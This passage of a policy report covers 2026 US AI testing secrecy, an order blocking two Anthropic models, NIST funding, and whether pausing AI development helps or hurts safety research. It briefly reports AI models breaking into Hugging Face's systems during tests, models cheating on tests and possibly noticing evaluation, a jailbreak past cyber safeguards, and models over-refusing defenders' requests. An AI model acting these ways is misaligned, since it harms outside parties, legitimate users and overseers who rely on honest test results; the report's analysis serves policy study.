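The administration hasn't explained this pattern, but the pattern fits both of its aims. Reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models help American companies compete. Reports on American models could reveal trade secrets or working attacks, and might embarrass the developers whose cooperation the center needs.

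A five-week pause probably did little harm to research. The lack of reports on American models matters more because those models are the most capable.

### The unpublished testing framework

The administration has also kept secret how the voluntary reviews work. On August 3, a White House official said that the rules, which officials call the framework, were complete, but did not say what they contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went over the rules with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

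Even these companies had to work largely from memory. Officials had shared a draft for comment but didn't let anyone scan or photograph the final version, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies without an invitation, researchers and allied governments knew even less. Axios also reported that nobody outside the process could tell whether any foreign government would get early access to models.

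The White House declined to comment on the decision, so its reasons are unclear. Keeping the framework secret might make it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the threshold. But the order classifies only the tests. Officials could keep the hacking problems secret and still publish the procedure for requesting a review or choosing a trusted partner, which is much less sensitive.

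Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the government can't regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules." Secrecy could also reduce testing. Some people in the industry worried that companies not at the briefing would not volunteer for reviews they knew so little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

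In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that powerful AI needs consistent checks against public benchmarks for safety. Taylor set up the US center and now runs an AI company. The test questions can stay private even if the benchmarks are public, as Gray Swan's do.

In September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four government offices under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. The group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that officials could use secret rules to favor some companies and punish others, and that this administration has retaliated against AI companies before. Its lead lawyer on the case told the AI researcher Gary Marcus that openness would also let experts outside the government find mistakes.

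Within two weeks of the lawsuit, the government released 132 pages but blacked out almost everything of interest, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration then refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

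The framework has no process for companies to report publicly on harm that a model causes before its release, according to people familiar with it who spoke to Axios. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during tests, and OpenAI chose to publish its account of the incident. The omission directly affects safety research because other developers could learn less from the next incident if the company responsible kept quiet.

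### Closer ties to the White House

By November, officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials cited by ABC News. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that might upset the technology industry. The halt makes this fear reasonable because it showed White House officials could stop the center from publishing even before the new arrangement. But the center was never fully independent, since the commerce secretary also answers to the president.

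Supporters think closer ties would bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. They may be right about attention. The center's tests seem to have had little influence when the administration restricted two Anthropic models in June, and staff who speak regularly with the president's advisers would be more likely to be heard. But if the center becomes mainly a private adviser to the president, the government may make better decisions while other researchers learn less from the center's work.

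ABC News points to car safety as a possible model for a more open system. Government engineers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards. In September, Trump asked leading AI companies to join a voluntary safety pact and do "tremendous self-policing," but by November the administration hadn't said how it would check that they kept their promises.

### The order to block two Anthropic models

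On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Lutnick ordered the company to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees in the United States, from using them. The administration feared intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models for cyberattacks. It believed a jailbreak could bypass a safeguard meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws for attackers.

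Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. The company said the jailbreak had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard widely could "essentially halt" the release of new frontier models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted an open process set out in law and based on technical facts.

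The restrictions lasted 18 days, according to a letter from five Democratic senators published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). Selected partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the government lifted all restrictions on June 30. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 from June 26, after talks with the administration, and released it publicly on July 9.

In the letter, dated August 3, the senators accept that the administration may have had real security concerns. They object mainly that nobody could predict what the administration would do. They argue that if the government can shut down a leading American model overnight for reasons it doesn't publish, customers and allied governments may choose Chinese models instead. The senators note that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June order, although the rise could have had other causes.

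Blocking harmful requests can also hamper people who defend computer networks. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because American models refused too many of its requests. Those refusals came from the models' own safeguards, not the June order, but strict government limits could push more defenders and researchers toward models with weaker safeguards.

The shutdown must have interrupted some outside safety research, though the senators don't mention this among its harms. University researchers can't test a model's safeguards while the model is offline. The order also appears to have covered the UK institute's staff, who were still testing Fable 5 when it went on sale. Some of Anthropic's safety researchers are probably foreign nationals too, so a strict reading of the order would have kept them from working on the company's most advanced models.

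The total loss was probably small. Only work that needed these two models had to stop, and much of it could resume in July. If dangerous systems were two years away, 18 days would be about 2.5% of the remaining time. The order would do more lasting harm if it made researchers or foreign governments reluctant to build long projects around American models, because they could lose access again without notice.

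The senators asked the administration to name its criteria, legal powers and responsible officials, and to explain how companies could appeal. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the government's tests. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, and said only a law could provide a rigorous and predictable system.

### Less money for NIST, more for the center

The Trump administration has proposed cutting NIST's overall budget without singling out AI testing for cuts. For fiscal year 2026, it requested about $833 million for the agency, 28% less than NIST had received in 2025. Congress instead approved about $1.85 billion, according to *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, published by ASME, an association of mechanical engineers. ASME describes the fiscal year 2027 request as a 55% reduction.

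That percentage makes the proposed cut to NIST's own work look about twice as large as it is, because more than a third of the 2026 money was for earmarks, local projects that individual members of Congress had chosen. The table separates earmarks from NIST's other spending, in millions of dollars, using figures from *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two agency officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

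| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested | 2027 House version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Building work | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Total without earmarks | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

Excluding earmarks, the 2027 request is 28% below the 2026 budget. More than half of that cut would come from ending a program that advises small manufacturers and has little to do with AI safety. The laboratories would lose 14% of their funding.

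Within the smaller laboratory budget, the center's funding would rise from $11 million to $28 million. With the increase, the administration wants to speed up American AI innovation and spread American AI around the world, and it wants the center to lead the country's testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The request doesn't divide the $17 million increase between these two aims, so only part of it may go to safety research.

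Even if all of it did, the center would be fairly small. The Institute for Progress estimated that a minimal center would cost $26 million a year and one able to do all its assigned work would cost $84 million. The rest of the laboratories would have almost 16% less to spend, which could also hurt the center if it relies on their specialists or equipment.

The House proposed almost the same total for the laboratories as the administration did, but that total doesn't show whether the center's increase is included. In mid-June, the House and Senate still had to agree on a final budget. Fiscal year 2027 began in October, and in November ABC News still reported the center's allocation as $10 million a year.

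In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill that would make the center permanent and authorize $20 million a year for it, twice what it was receiving. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate budget law.

The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million because of the extra work members expected from the center. He then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported the higher figure, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

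At a hearing in July, Obernolte asked the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, whether the center had enough money. Kratsios said it could "certainly benefit from more resources" and that the government struggles to recruit testers, who can earn much more at private companies. His answer is the clearest acknowledgment by a senior White House official that a shortage of money limits AI testing. Kratsios wanted the center to attract talented people for temporary postings, but Obernolte still thought it would eventually need close to $100 million a year.

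Money for one government center can't make up for losses at other agencies. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that deep cuts to federal agencies make it harder to trust that the administration can oversee AI risks. If the government center finds a flaw, the agencies that protect hospitals or power grids still need staff who can act on the warning.

### Whether officials estimated the effect on risk

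Neither government appears to have published an estimate of how much these decisions would raise or lower risk. Executive Order 14409 contains no such figure, and NIST's budget presentation lists what the center would do with more money but not how much that would reduce risk. The British government gave no estimate when it renamed its institute.

One reason is that US agencies normally have to estimate costs and benefits only for major regulations, and neither an instruction to stop publishing reports nor a voluntary testing program is a regulation. Another is that some of the evidence is secret, so nobody outside the government can check whether officials know of attacks that would justify the restrictions.

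The senators came closest to asking for an estimate when they asked whether the administration had assessed the risk that its restrictions might lead people to adopt Chinese models, and what it would do to prevent that. In November, the White House said Trump had asked a council of science advisers for a report on AI risks. The report could consider what the public loses when the center keeps its findings private.

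Even a rough estimate of how withholding safety reports affects risk would help governments decide whether to do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety research removes 5 percentage points of risk, and that each 1% cut in research reduces this benefit by 0.4%. If the withheld reports make up 1% of useful research and other work replaces half of what is lost, withholding them adds 0.01 percentage points of risk, or one chance in 10,000. Secrecy would be worthwhile if it prevented more harm than that. It could do so if a report contained a working attack that few people could discover on their own.

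But officials can leave out the attack and publish the rest, as the US center and the UK institute did with Kimi K3. To justify withholding whole reports on American models, officials would have to show that the remaining parts are dangerous too, and they haven't publicly tried to.

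## How limits on AI development would affect safety research

The US restrictions of 2026 were mainly about security, but some researchers and company leaders want limits to slow AI development until safety research catches up. Their proposals include pausing the development of more capable models, capping the computing power used to train them and banning research that makes AI more capable.

Limits on AI development would give safety researchers more time before dangerous systems arrive. But researchers might have to wait longer for newer models or ask permission for some experiments. They could also lose funding, because AI companies pay for much of the research and a long halt would reduce their income.

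### Belrose's argument against a pause

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely, partly by damaging alignment research.

In Belrose's view, researchers align AI systems by trial and error, repeatedly observing how a model behaves and adjusting its training. During a pause, they could do this only with models they could already control fairly well, so they would learn little about the problems of stronger ones.

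Belrose expected a pause to return alignment research to its state before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and worked mostly on theory. By Belrose's account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that led much of this work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. Belrose expected false ideas to survive again during a pause because nobody could test them.

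Governments would also have to decide which research could continue. Many alignment methods make models more useful as well as safer, so Belrose expected officials to require approval for safety projects, which would slow them as drug regulators slow medical research.

The end of a pause could be dangerous too, because chips would keep improving during it. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. If developers could suddenly use all of that computing power for training, AI might improve too fast for researchers to find and fix new problems. After a one-year pause, a dollar would buy only about 32% more, so this objection matters much more for long pauses.

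Belrose also assumed that some countries would refuse to join, and that the least cautious researchers would go to work for developers there. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the 2023 debate, describes a similar problem among companies, where those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey.

One critic defended a national pause as a stopgap while governments worked on stronger international rules. Belrose replied that those rules might never come. Belrose opposed even a global pause, arguing that an authority powerful enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

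### What researchers can learn from existing models

The years before GPT-3 were more productive than Belrose suggests. Researchers invented RLHF during that period, and Belrose counts it among the field's great advances. They didn't need a powerful model to invent it, although they did need one to find out how well it worked on a chatbot.

Researchers can also learn much more from the models available now. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to slow AI down but considers the 2023 letter premature. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, he compares studying the alignment of that era's models to learning human psychology from bacteria. If development had stopped in late 2026, researchers would have had models that had attacked outsiders, cheated on tests and possibly noticed when they were being tested. They could have spent years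 on those problems without a stronger model.

It is less clear whether their solutions would work on stronger models later. The methods that AI agents devised in 2026 carried over to other models in only some cases. Some dangers may also appear only in systems too capable for people to check, and researchers could not observe those dangers during a pause.

Slowing development would avoid much of this problem. Researchers would still get new models but would have longer to study each one before the next arrived. Each year of research would be more useful, because the findings would stay relevant for longer and developers would have time to use them in the next model. Belrose's own argument supports this kind of slowdown. Belrose considers sudden jumps in capability the main source of catastrophic risk because they leave no time to correct mistakes.

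### When extra time makes up for slower research

An example with invented numbers shows how much lost research a delay can make up for. Suppose a dangerous capability is T years away and researchers produce one unit of safety work a year. A limit delays the capability by one year but reduces their output by 20% throughout, including the extra year.

Safety work without the limit = T

Safety work with the limit = 0.8 × (T + 1)

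The limit increases total safety work if 0.8 × (T + 1) is greater than T, that is, when T is less than 4. With the limit, researchers complete 2.4 units instead of 2 if the capability is two years away, but 5.6 instead of 6 if it is six years away.

If a limit delays a capability from T years away to T + d years away, more safety research is done in total before the capability arrives, as long as the limit cuts yearly output by less than d / (T + d). For a one-year delay, this threshold is 50% if the capability was one year away, but about 6% if it was 15 years away. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI will probably be able to take over AI research from people in 2027 unless there is a substantial slowdown. If they are right, a one-year delay could be worthwhile even if it sharply reduced yearly safety research.

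The example assumes that the 20% loss lasts for the whole period. If research slows only during the extra year, the limit adds 0.8 units, however far away the capability is. The example also assumes that the field stays the same size. If its output would otherwise grow by 20% a year, close to the recent growth in technical staff, the break-even point moves from four years to almost nine, because the extra year comes at the end, when the field is largest.

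Belrose would probably reject the 20% figure. If research on old models were almost worthless and the loss were 90%, a one-year delay would help only if the capability were less than about six weeks away.

But a limit could also increase safety research, because developers could move people into it from work on making AI more capable. By Olson's count, four leading developers could double their safety staff by moving about 3.5% of their other employees. The new staff would have less experience, though, and would need supervision.

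A limit gives safety researchers more time only if it delays the dangerous system. If a rival ignores the limit and builds that system on the original date, researchers lose output without gaining time.

### How proposed limits treat safety research

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft international agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and require monitoring of those that use more than 10^22. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 by outside estimates, so a new model could use at most about a twentieth as much. The agreement would also ban research that makes violations harder to detect or brings AI closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

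People could keep using existing AI applications, so researchers could still look for jailbreaks in today's models or study how they work inside. They would need an exception to train a large new model for a safety experiment. The agreement's technical body could grant exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations.

The ban on research would be harder to apply. A study of why a training method makes models deceptive might also show how to train more capable ones, and officials would have to decide whether to allow it before anyone knew the results. Belrose's concern about slow approvals applies here. Exceptions can limit the harm to safety research. When the US government paused funding for some risky virus experiments from 2014 to 2017, it allowed exceptions for work urgently needed to protect public health.

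Other proposals would keep a limit in place until safety research reaches a goal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific milestone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but prefer other ways of slowing AI down, partly because developers could game the measure.

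Amodei similarly wants the government to block models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security," according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Such limits would give companies a commercial reason to fund safety research, because they could not train or sell stronger models without it. Companies would also have a reason to exaggerate their progress, so someone independent would have to judge when they had made the required improvements.

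Amodei's proposed waiting period favors safety research more directly. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable. The proposal would not stop safety researchers from studying the model or using it in their own work, so they would have it before capability researchers did. The rule would depend on telling safety research from capability research, which is difficult for work such as RLHF.

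The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. Safety experiments also need computing power, so if the cap covered them, companies would have to divide the permitted amount between safety and capability experiments. If the cap exempted safety experiments, companies could get around it by labeling capability experiments as safety work.

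### Anthropic's delayed training run

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei announced steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

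Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to dozens it had moved in recent months. Amodei may extend the delay if the company hasn't made enough progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

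Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project estimates the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The estimate comes from the group's model of how AI development speeds up as AI does more of the research. Because the delay stops only the pretraining run, Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep testing ideas in smaller experiments. The postponed run can then start with better methods, which recovers much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but it still implies that Anthropic will make up almost all of the six weeks, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "far from all."

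Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. In a comment on a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the company might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to later stages of training as usual. Another replied that if the company were presenting a routine step as a pause, an employee would probably reveal it.

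Waiting periods would delay AI more if companies kept using them. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long different waiting periods would delay superintelligence. The table combines these results with Lifland's estimate for the training delay. The last column uses the formula d / (T + d) and assumes the danger would otherwise arrive in one year.

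| Limit | Estimated delay | Loss of yearly safety research that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Less than 1% |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | 9% |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | 26% |

The first row measures the delay to dangerous capabilities and the others measure the delay to superintelligence, so the rows are only roughly comparable. None of these limits seems likely to reduce safety research by as much as the table allows. Anthropic's researchers have to wait six weeks longer for one new model, but they can keep experimenting on the models they have.

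The transfer of staff will probably help safety research more than the delay itself. The delay gives the roughly 1,100 people in the field two to three extra days each, or six to nine person-years in total. One hundred people who move to safety for a year add 100 person-years, although some will work on protecting Anthropic's systems and many will need time to learn the field.

Amodei argued in September that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China temporarily pause frontier research together, as Semafor reported. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible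 and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

A slowdown lasting many years would make Belrose's objections more serious. Unused computing power would build up, and if development stopped completely, researchers would be studying increasingly outdated models. An agreement could reduce both problems by letting developers train slightly stronger models at set intervals, giving safety researchers time to study each one before the next.
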